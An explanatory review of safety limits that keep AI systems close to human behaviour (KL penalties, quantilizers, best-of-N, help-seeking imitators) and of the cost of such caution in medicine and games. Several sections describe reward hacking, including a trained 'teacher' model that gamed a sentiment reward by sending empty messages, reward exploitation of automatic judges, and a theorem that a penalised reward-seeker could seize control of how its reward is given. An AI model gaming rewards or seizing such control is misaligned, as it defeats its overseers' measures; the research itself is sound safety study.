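Other developers still rely on the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, uses a penalty strength of 0.1. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a model with a trillion parameters, removing the penalty made training collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that a much weaker penalty of 0.005 only moderately reduced collapse in a small model. In the last two cases the penalty mainly keeps training stable, and training can be stable even if the model moves too far from human text to be safe. None of these papers shows what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do with their strongest models.

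Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective refers to the original model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Many methods, including the one used to train Aryabhata 2, still limit how much each update can change the model. But small changes compound, so a hundred updates that each make an action 10% more likely multiply its probability by almost 14,000.

A stated penalty may also not have its intended effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four ways of building the penalty into training and found that only one pushes the model, on average, in the direction the formula calls for. Another has no effect on average, so using it amounts to training without a penalty. A third, one of the most popular, pushes to some extent in the wrong direction, although training with it remained stable. The reported value of β is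 therefore a poor guide to how far a model has moved.

The reference is also not always a model of human text. Shah and colleagues use each model's starting version as the reference, and one of these was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. If each round of training starts from the previous round's model and uses it as the new reference, the model can drift a long way over many rounds while staying close to its reference in each one.

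There is also direct evidence that the penalty may not stop a model from exploiting its reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to score well with an automatic judge, both without a penalty and with penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge not used in training showed similar exploitation at every setting. A strong enough penalty would have prevented the exploitation by keeping the model almost unchanged, but it would also have prevented any improvement.

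### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve the system's goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, favouring actions in proportion to how likely a person is to take them. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1% of human-like actions.

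This can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was. If q is 0.01, for example, discarding 99% of the probability and rescaling the rest makes the remaining actions 100 times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that the expected harm from using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the human-like actions. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so if harm is never negative, multiplying each probability by at most 1/q multiplies the sum by at most 1/q.

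Suppose people doing an office task cause a $1 million data leak once in 100,000 attempts, an expected cost of $10 per task. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes the leak at most once in 1,000 attempts, an expected cost of at most $1,000 per task. It reaches this limit if all the actions that cause leaks rank in the top 1%. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one leak would then be 63%, compared with 1% for people. The limit is therefore useful only if the human level of harm is very low.

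The table compares quantilizers with KL limits of the same size, for an action that people take once in a million times.

| Fraction q | KL from human-like actions | Highest probability with the quantilizer | Highest probability with an equal KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 0.001% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 0.01% | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 0.1% | 55% |

A chi-squared penalty falls between the two. It grows with the average ratio of new to old probabilities instead of the average logarithm of that ratio. If the average ratio is capped at 100, as with the 0.01-quantilizer, the one-in-a-million action can happen about 1% of the time. This penalty is also closely related to coverage, because dividing the number of records by the average ratio gives the approximate effective sample size.

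Taylor's guarantee has gaps, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires ranking plans instead of single actions.

Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than the stated goal suggests. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10, so the average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the half with hidden harm. If the hidden benefits and harms have no limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

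Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks, with 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flawed goal in all three. In one task, the program was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop but was rewarded for leaning forward, so it made the robot lean forward and fall over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

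### Choosing the best of many replies

Developers already use best-of-N sampling, which is close to a quantilizer. A model writes N replies to the same prompt, and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. No reply can become more than N times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured how this affects coverage. They used school maths problems, three language models and two scoring programs. For each of 3,973 problems, they treated one of the model's replies as the recorded reply, then tested how well these records could predict the accuracy of best-of-N. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 when N was 1 to about 25 when N was 256 and about 10 when it was 512.

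These figures are close to what theory predicts. If no two replies have the same score, the effective sample size is the number of records times (2N − 1)/N², which gives about 31 for N = 256 and 16 for N = 512. Coverage therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, however good the scoring program is.

| Scoring program and model | Change in accuracy with N = 256 | Change with the safe rule |
|---|---|---|
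| Skywork, Gemma | +23.7 points | +16.2 to +20.6 points |
| OASST, Gemma | +4.2 points | +3.3 to +4.0 points |
| OASST, Llama | −0.5 points | about 0 |
| OASST, Qwen | −1.5 points | 0 to −0.2 points |

The safe rule in the last column chooses N using a lower confidence bound on the improvement, and keeps N at 1 if no bound is above zero. The ranges cover two ways of estimating accuracy from the records. One uses only importance weights, and the other also uses a model that predicts whether a reply is correct.

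With Qwen and the OASST scorer, any N above 1 lowered accuracy. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy still did harm in about three-quarters of 100 repetitions. The safe rule was meant to limit harm to at most about 5% of repetitions, but did harm in 1% with weights alone and 14% with the added model. Schweisthal and colleagues attribute the excess to confidence intervals that were too narrow at large N, where few records counted. When they allowed N to reach 512, the rate with the added model rose from 14% to 33%.

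The first row shows that replies can be good even when coverage is poor. With a good scoring program, accuracy rose by almost 24 points, even though the old records could barely have predicted it. Poor coverage hardly matters for maths problems, since developers can generate new replies and check the answers. It matters much more for medical or legal advice, where it may take years to find out whether a reply was good.

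*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" in a related sense, for the probability that a model gives to high-quality replies. It proves that this coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. If 1% of a model's replies are good, 256 attempts will include at least one good reply 92% of the time. If only one in 10,000 is good, that falls to 2.5%. Ordinary training on text improves this coverage faster than it improves the model's overall predictions. But a model can give substantial probability to both good and dangerous replies, so these results don't show what happens when the scorer rates dangerous replies above good ones.

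A KL penalty guarantees coverage only if the reference model also produced the records. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) shows that in that case the best policy under the penalty takes only actions the reference model could take, so the concentrability coefficient is finite. It can still be very large, and in the 6.2-nat example it is 500,000. If developers collected ratings of replies from an older model and use a newer one as the reference, the penalty keeps the system near the newer model, which may do things that nobody rated.

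Hao and colleagues also prove that the penalty can reduce the amount of data needed. Halving the error in the penalised objective takes about twice as many records, instead of four times as many. However, without pessimism (an explicit allowance for uncertainty), their bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the square of the number of decisions. For ten decisions and a penalty of strength 1, the factor is about 10⁴⁸. Adding pessimism removes this factor, so their best guarantee uses both pessimism and the penalty.

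### Close to the imitator but far from people

So far, we have not distinguished the reference model from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues show why the distinction matters. KL depends on the order of the two policies, and training on human text makes the KL from people to the imitator small. This training mainly penalises the imitator for giving too little probability to what people do, and hardly penalises it for giving some probability to things they never do.

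Suppose people asked to free up disk space never delete the backups, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1%. People's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A new model that deletes the backups half the time has a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite one from people, because they never delete the backups.

More training data should make such errors rarer in familiar situations, but the paper's main theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that starts by giving some weight to every computer program that could describe human behaviour, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. The imitator then raises the weight of programs that predict the recorded actions well, and it makes predictions by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

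The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that describes human behaviour, and an event that has never happened, such as the first email from a particular office.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is only slightly longer, because it needs just a description of the event, a description of the reward and a short search procedure.
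4. Since the event has never happened, both programs have predicted every recorded action equally well. The records cannot lower the weight of one relative to the other.
5. The imitator therefore still gives the reward-seeking programs a fixed share of its weight when the event occurs. A new model can switch to their behaviour at a limited, one-off cost in KL.

If the extra instructions take 100 bits, the reward-seeking programs keep a share of at least 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The KL divergence from following them is then at most about 69 nats over the rest of the system's life. Over a million further actions, that averages at most about 0.00007 nats per action. The 100 bits is only an illustration, since the true length depends on the programming language and the event.

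This limit on the penalty does not depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data increases, the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

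The theorem rests on the assumptions that the reward is an imperfect measure and that the surest way to maximise it permanently may be to seize control of how people award it. In that case, a KL limit loose enough to allow useful work may also allow a model to seize that control. The theorem does not imply that high reward is always bad.

Some other limits would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if the limit were on the total difference in probabilities between the policy and the reference, only actions with the highest possible reward would become more likely. This would hold even if the reference were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

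### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a second program, which initially behaved much like Mixtral, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive an automatic classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

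The usual fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. The teacher ignored a weak penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, but learned nothing when the penalty was strong. The researchers therefore built the teacher so that its KL from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation, which is stricter than normal practice.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each. Because empty messages are short, the teacher could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. The first few empty messages used much of its budget, but later ones used little. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also learned to use single instead of double line breaks, which made room for even more replies.

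GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Empty messages were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the 10-nat teacher, and more frequent in longer conversations with the 20-nat teacher.

A KL of 10 nats means that the trained teacher's conversations are typically about 22,000 times as likely as they would be under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They conclude that the trained teacher stayed close to Mixtral but moved much further from how people behave.

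That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Mixtral imitates text, including broken transcripts and blank forms, and a document with three empty entries in a row often continues with a fourth. Mixtral may have predicted such documents accurately. If so, the mistake was to treat closeness to all human text as closeness to how a teacher behaves, and that mistake would be just as serious for a safety rule. The analysis also included only six runs, after the researchers left out a seventh whose teacher had not learned to earn as much reward.

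### How well the theorem fits real models

The ideal imitator in the theorem could not run on any computer. A real network is limited in size and does not keep a list of every program that fits its data. It might learn that people stay cautious when something new happens, and give very little probability to a sudden change in character. The theorem also proves only that a suitable high-reward policy exists. Reinforcement learning would still have to find it, and the program in the experiment was far too weak to plan to take control of its reward.

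The experiment supports part of the argument, since training took a simple pattern to which the imitator gave some probability and made it dominant. But that pattern, silence, was not a response to an unprecedented event. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test the claim that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple because it earns a high reward. No later experiment appears to have tested the full theorem on a large model.

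An imitator can correctly predict what people would most likely do in a new situation and still give a disastrous action a 1% probability. The penalty depends on the probabilities of these other actions too. This weakens the objection that a system able to work out what earns reward in a new situation could probably also work out what people would normally do there.

The problem comes from combining imitation with a search for reward. In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction. This is consistent with the theorem. A plain imitator that gives a strange action a probability of one in a million will take it about once in a million times, whereas a reward-seeking system may search for that action.

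### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the help-seeking imitator described earlier as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the person for help.

Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to a doctor giving a drug and another assigns 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, so it gives the drug 40% of the time, withholds it 30% of the time, and asks the doctor the remaining 30% of the time. If a third plausible model assigns zero probability to giving the drug, the imitator never gives it on its own and asks the doctor 70% of the time.

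As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A new model's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the person. If the new model gave any probability to an action the person would never take, its KL would be infinite and exceed any finite limit.

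In the paper that introduced this imitator, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate how often it needs help, using a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it needed the agent's help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in about three steps out of eight, so the agent had to handle roughly 4% of the requests.

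Human behaviour in general is far harder to model. The imitator has to consider every model whose share of the weight exceeds a threshold, and that threshold has to be lower than the true model's initial weight to keep the true model in the set with high probability. If describing a person takes a million bits, the initial weight is 1 in 2^1,000,000. The imitator would have to consider an immense number of rival models until the person's answers ruled them out, and it would keep asking the person whenever the models disagreed.

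The theory guarantees that the cubes of the probabilities of asking add up to a finite number. The probability must therefore fall towards zero, but it can fall slowly. For example, a probability that shrinks as 1/t^0.4, where t is the number of decisions so far, satisfies the guarantee and still leads to about 6,600 questions in the first million decisions.

Plaut and colleagues use a situation's similarity to earlier ones, rather than disagreement between models, to decide when to ask for advice. For a language model, this would require a measure of similarity between conversations that shows when advice from one applies to another, even though two requests that differ by a single word can need opposite answers.

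Nobody has built a practical version of the help-seeking imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. If all the models learned from similar text, they could share the same mistake, and the imitator could then fail to ask for help. Keeping a system close to human behaviour could also limit how far it surpasses people.

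Even a perfect version of this method would make a model only as safe as the people it imitates. Human text includes fraud, threats and bad medical advice, so an accurate imitator of everyone who writes online would give these some probability. The guarantee is useful only if developers choose demonstrators who never do the things the developers want to prevent, which leaves far less text to train on.

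## What is lost by leaving poorly covered cases alone

Keeping a system close to what people already do can preserve their mistakes. If a drug would have cured patients who never received it, leaving practice unchanged harms them, just as a bad new treatment would.

### The next 1,000 patients in each group

Suppose another 1,000 patients arrive in each group of the original hospital example. As before, treating everyone in group A leads to about 50 more recoveries. In group B, doctors would normally treat only ten, so treating everyone changes the care of 990 people.

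| True recovery rate with the drug in group B | Change in recoveries if doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|
| 35% | −149 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 70% | +198 |
| 93% | +426 |

If the true rate is 70%, as in the ten recorded cases, leaving group B alone means 198 fewer recoveries, about four times the gain in group A. If it is 35%, the bottom of the confidence interval, leaving group B alone prevents 149 losses.

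If 70% and 35% were the only possible figures, treating everyone would be the better bet when the probability that the true figure is 70% was above 43%. If causing a patient not to recover is three times as bad as missing a recovery, that probability would have to be above 69%.

The ten recorded patients provide some evidence, but the conclusion to draw from them depends on one's prior belief. The next table assumes that these patients are typical of group B. In its last two rows, the prior belief has as much weight as records of 100 patients.

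| Belief before seeing the ten patients | Estimated recovery rate afterwards | Expected change from treating everyone | Harm weight at which leaving group B alone becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every recovery rate is equally likely | 67% | +165 | 22 |
| The drug probably makes little difference (about 50%) | 52% | +18 | 2.6 |
| The drug is probably harmful (about 40%) | 43% | −72 | Already better |

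The harm weight is how many times worse a lost recovery is than a missed one. Someone who holds the first belief but still leaves group B alone acts as if the weight were above 22. Few people would defend such a high weight when the two patients end up equally ill. But the third belief may be reasonable, since doctors who almost never give a drug to certain patients may know why it would hurt them. With a rule based only on coverage, nobody has to settle these questions, because the rule always keeps existing practice where coverage is poor.

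### When everyone does the same thing

The possible gain from a better treatment is largest when nobody receives it yet, which is also when the records contain no evidence about it. A mistake that all doctors share is therefore both the most harmful kind and the hardest to find in records. Uniform practice is often right, as when surgeons wash their hands before operating, but a coverage test cannot distinguish a well-founded habit from a shared mistake because both leave few records of the alternative.

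In the 1940s, doctors began giving premature babies large amounts of oxygen. *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a 2026 history of the eye disease that followed, describes a general belief that oxygen was always beneficial. Some babies breathed more than 70% oxygen for weeks. According to *NeOProM*, the protocol for a later analysis of oxygen trials, the disease had blinded about 10,000 infants by 1954. Three randomised trials, with only 341 infants in total, then proved that unrestricted oxygen was a major cause. If practice was as uniform as these accounts suggest, a system that changed only well-covered decisions would have kept giving the oxygen.

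Doctors then made the opposite mistake by restricting premature babies to less than 40% oxygen. One later estimate is that 16 babies died for every one whose sight this saved. The trial evidence had seemed reassuring. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a review of the field, reports that in one large study less oxygen halved the rate of the blinding disease, while mortality was 21% in one group and 22% in the other. But even if all 341 infants had been in a single trial with two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference in mortality would have been almost nine percentage points. That many infants is enough to detect a common harm but too few to rule out a substantial rise in deaths.

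Shared mistakes have continued since the 1950s. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 established practices that were no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. These accounted for about 24% of the trials that tested an established practice. The share for medicine as a whole is probably lower, because researchers tend to test practices they doubt. One example is compression stockings after a stroke, which national guidelines recommended. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, blood clots were equally common with and without the stockings, but 5% of those who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others.

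A system can also create uniform practice itself. Once it gives everyone in group A the drug, new records no longer show how those patients do without it. If a new strain of the disease makes the drug useless, nobody can detect this by comparing treated and untreated patients. Leaving a random 5% of group A untreated would preserve the comparison, but about five fewer patients per 1,000 would recover while the drug still works.

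### Who bears the cost

Treating everyone in group A but leaving group B alone widens the gap between their recovery rates from about 5 percentage points to about 10. That may be unavoidable if doctors had a medical reason for rarely treating group B. But if they rarely treated these patients because they are poorer, live far from a specialist or have symptoms that doctors tend to dismiss, the system continues that neglect, and the coverage test makes it look like caution.

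Evidence about treating group B also accumulates slowly. Only about ten in every 1,000 patients in the group receive the drug, so the hospital would need another 9,000 patients to reach its threshold of 100 treated cases.

Randomised evidence is uneven too. In the review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 92% of the trials that overturned a practice took place in high-income countries. One trial elsewhere tested vitamin A supplements in almost 23,000 newborns in Ghana, after an international expert group had supported giving them to young infants. Mortality was 24.5 per 1,000 with the supplements and 21.8 without, a difference that could be due to chance but doesn't suggest a benefit. Without local trials, people may miss out on good treatments or keep receiving useless ones.

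Group B lacks evidence about how the drug affects patients like them. Giving them the drug without that evidence would not clearly be fairer, since they would then bear the risk of a poorly tested treatment.

### Games with and without human data

Researchers can use games to measure how much performance is lost by staying close to human behaviour, because they can vary how closely a program follows it and count the wins. The programs can try any move in simulation, so these experiments test the effect of staying close to human behaviour, not of a rule that limits changes to cases it covers well.

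AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program for the board game Go, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it beat AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games, but it also had an older design, so this result does not isolate the effect of human data. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same basic design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-built features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

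The researchers also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero came to choose some corner sequences that human players had not known, and a program confined to well-recorded moves could not have found these. AlphaGo Zero could safely do without precedent because the rules of Go are exact, every game has a clear result and losing millions of practice games harms nobody.

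Staying moderately close to people can make a program both stronger and more human-like. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) combined a network that imitates people with a search through possible future moves. In Go, the imitator alone predicted 57.8% of professional moves. Adding search raised this to 58.5% when the program stayed moderately close to the imitator, but lowered it to 57.1% when the program strayed further. In both chess and Go, the program with some settings beat the imitator alone in more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves better, because good players plan ahead and pure imitation captures this poorly.

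Human data matters more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete but need one another's help. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports on four programs entered in a 200-game tournament without written or spoken negotiation. Each game had one program and six people, so an equal share of the points would be about 14%.

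| Program | How it used human games | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to do well against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

DORA's method produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where cooperation is impossible, but with seven players it learned conventions that people do not share. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. Both versions of Diplodocus chose most of their own moves with a very weak penalty for departing from human habits, while assuming that other players stayed closer to those habits. Much of the benefit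 may therefore have come from predicting people rather than acting like them.

### Driving among people

Driving also depends on shared conventions. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that programs rewarded only for reaching their goals and avoiding accidents tend to accelerate unnaturally and swerve too sharply. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human data it takes to correct this. Simulated cars practised with copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 60 years, with a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitates human drivers. The researchers then tested the cars among replays of real traffic.

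| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

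Half an hour of human driving cut collisions by two-thirds, and the remaining collisions were less violent. Trips also took longer, averaging 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8, and the cars left the road more often. The replayed drivers could not react to the cars, so the results may not carry over to real roads. In 200 especially difficult situations, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

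The penalty these researchers used takes the KL divergence in the opposite order from the usual one for language models. Like imitation training, it encourages human habits but does little to prevent actions that no person would take.

Imitation alone fails in situations that good drivers avoid. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of a driving program started close to the edge of the road. The one trained on expert driving drifted off the road, while the one trained by self-play slowed down and steered back. Experts rarely get that close to the edge, so their records contain few examples of how to recover.

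Staying close to human behaviour therefore helped programs when success depended on fitting in with people, but it held them back when only the result mattered and they could practise without harming anyone.

### Learning from records without pessimism

Some researchers question whether a system that learns from fixed records needs to avoid uncertain actions at all. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, start with a choice between an option that the records show pays out half the time and one that the records don't cover. A sufficiently pessimistic system always takes the known option. Their system considers many possible values for the unknown option, tries it briefly and keeps whichever turns out better.

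For example, suppose a system makes 100 choices and spends the first ten on the unknown option. If that option pays out 90% of the time, the system earns about 90 instead of the 50 it would get from the known option. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the system earns about 46. Trying the unknown option therefore risks a small loss for the chance of a large gain, as long as no single trial can be disastrous.

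Ni and colleagues extended this to simulated robots by training 100 models of how each environment might work. Their program, NEUBAY, uses these models to plan, with no penalty for uncertainty. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. In all four groups of tasks, the best pessimistic method in the comparison had a higher average score.

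NEUBAY was weakest on narrow records, which hospitals usually have because competent people who follow the same guidelines produce them. The researchers also chose some of its settings by testing it in the real environment, which a hospital could not safely do. NEUBAY still uses a coverage check of sorts, since it ends a simulated plan when the models' predictions differ more than they do for any recorded case. For safety-critical uses, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties.

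### Asking for what people cannot do

A rule based on human precedent seems to fail when people want an AI system to do something nobody has managed, such as eradicating a disease that still exists, because there is no record of how to do it.

Commenters on a post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues on the online forum LessWrong discussed the objection, mentioned earlier, that a system able to predict rewards in a new situation could also predict normal behaviour there. One replied that goals carry over to new situations further than methods do. People might gladly reward a system for winning at chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if it took steps that no person would take.

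The chess example is convincing because the rules prevent a strange move from doing damage outside the game. But a system could cure malaria by methods with terrible side effects. Unfamiliar methods are acceptable if something other than precedent limits the harm they can do.

Asking a person for help does not fully answer the objection either, because if nobody knows whether the drug works in group B, a doctor who takes over the decision can only guess. But much useful work requires only actions that people have already tried. For example, the 50 extra recoveries in group A come from giving everyone a treatment that half of them already receive.

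### Checking the result instead of the method

Sometimes people can check an outcome directly, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has used the method before. In 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures, and proof-checking software verified many of the proofs line by line. The software can confirm that a proof is correct even if it takes a route that no mathematician would have considered. A failed attempt does no harm, because the software rejects it before anyone relies on it.

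People still have to make sure that the formal statement says what they meant, because a check can leave something out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars without human data and penalised them for crossing a line on the road while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Most of the others happened because the training and test simulators defined a violation differently.

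A penalty for departing from human driving would probably have discouraged this trick, since people rarely avoid a red light that way. Following precedent can therefore guard against harms the designers forgot to check for.

Medicine has few checks as good as a proof checker. Survival after 90 days is a meaningful outcome, but by the time doctors know it, they cannot undo the treatment.

### Widening coverage

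If the main problem is a lack of evidence, people can collect more, most directly through a small randomised trial. Suppose the hospital randomises 200 patients from group B and gives the drug to 100 of them. If the true recovery rate with the drug is 35%, the trial loses about 15 recoveries, compared with 149 if everyone were treated. If the rate is 70%, the trial has about an 83% chance of showing a clear benefit. The hospital can then treat the remaining 800 patients, gaining almost 180 of the possible 198 recoveries in total.

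The patients in the trial bear the risk, and 100 treated patients are far too few to reveal rare harms.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) points out that in trials of a system's advice, clinicians can affect one another's results, for example when the advice leads them to compete for limited resources. Researchers may then have to randomise whole sites, which usually takes many more patients. Hospitals can also introduce a new guideline at different sites at different times. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) argues that planned changes like this provide information that ordinary records lack. But a staggered change can mislead if something else changes at the same time.

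The hospital could also shift practice gradually, as incremental policies do, by doubling the odds of treatment in group B after every 1,000 patients. About 20 patients would receive the drug in the first round, 39 in the second and 75 in the third, bringing the total past 100 after 3,000 patients instead of 9,000. If the recovery rate is really 35%, the extra treatment would result in about 15 fewer recoveries, a loss similar to the trial's.

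If doctors choose who gets the extra treatment, the new records may be as confounded as the old ones, so a computer should choose at random. Harm that takes years to appear may go unnoticed until after several increases. Where the propensity is zero, as with the alternative bail scores in Dane County, doubling the odds leaves it at zero.

A system can also start from recorded data and keep learning while in use. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) addresses how cautious such a system should be over time. Optimism means choosing the option with the highest upper confidence bound. In group B, the drug's recovery rate could be as low as 35%, so the pessimist would withhold it. The optimist would give it to everyone at first, because the rate could be as high as 93%.

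A pessimistic algorithm works well over a short period, when there is little time to benefit from anything learned. Over a long period, it may never discover that a rarely used option is better. An optimistic algorithm eventually finds the best option but can do much worse than existing practice at first. Sentenac and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that starts out close to pessimistic and becomes more optimistic as it makes more decisions. They prove that at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two.

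The proof limits the total loss but does not rule out a single catastrophe. It applies to repeated, separate choices whose results arrive immediately. In a hospital that receives 1,000 patients a year and measures survival after 90 days, the system would choose treatments for about 250 people before learning the first result.
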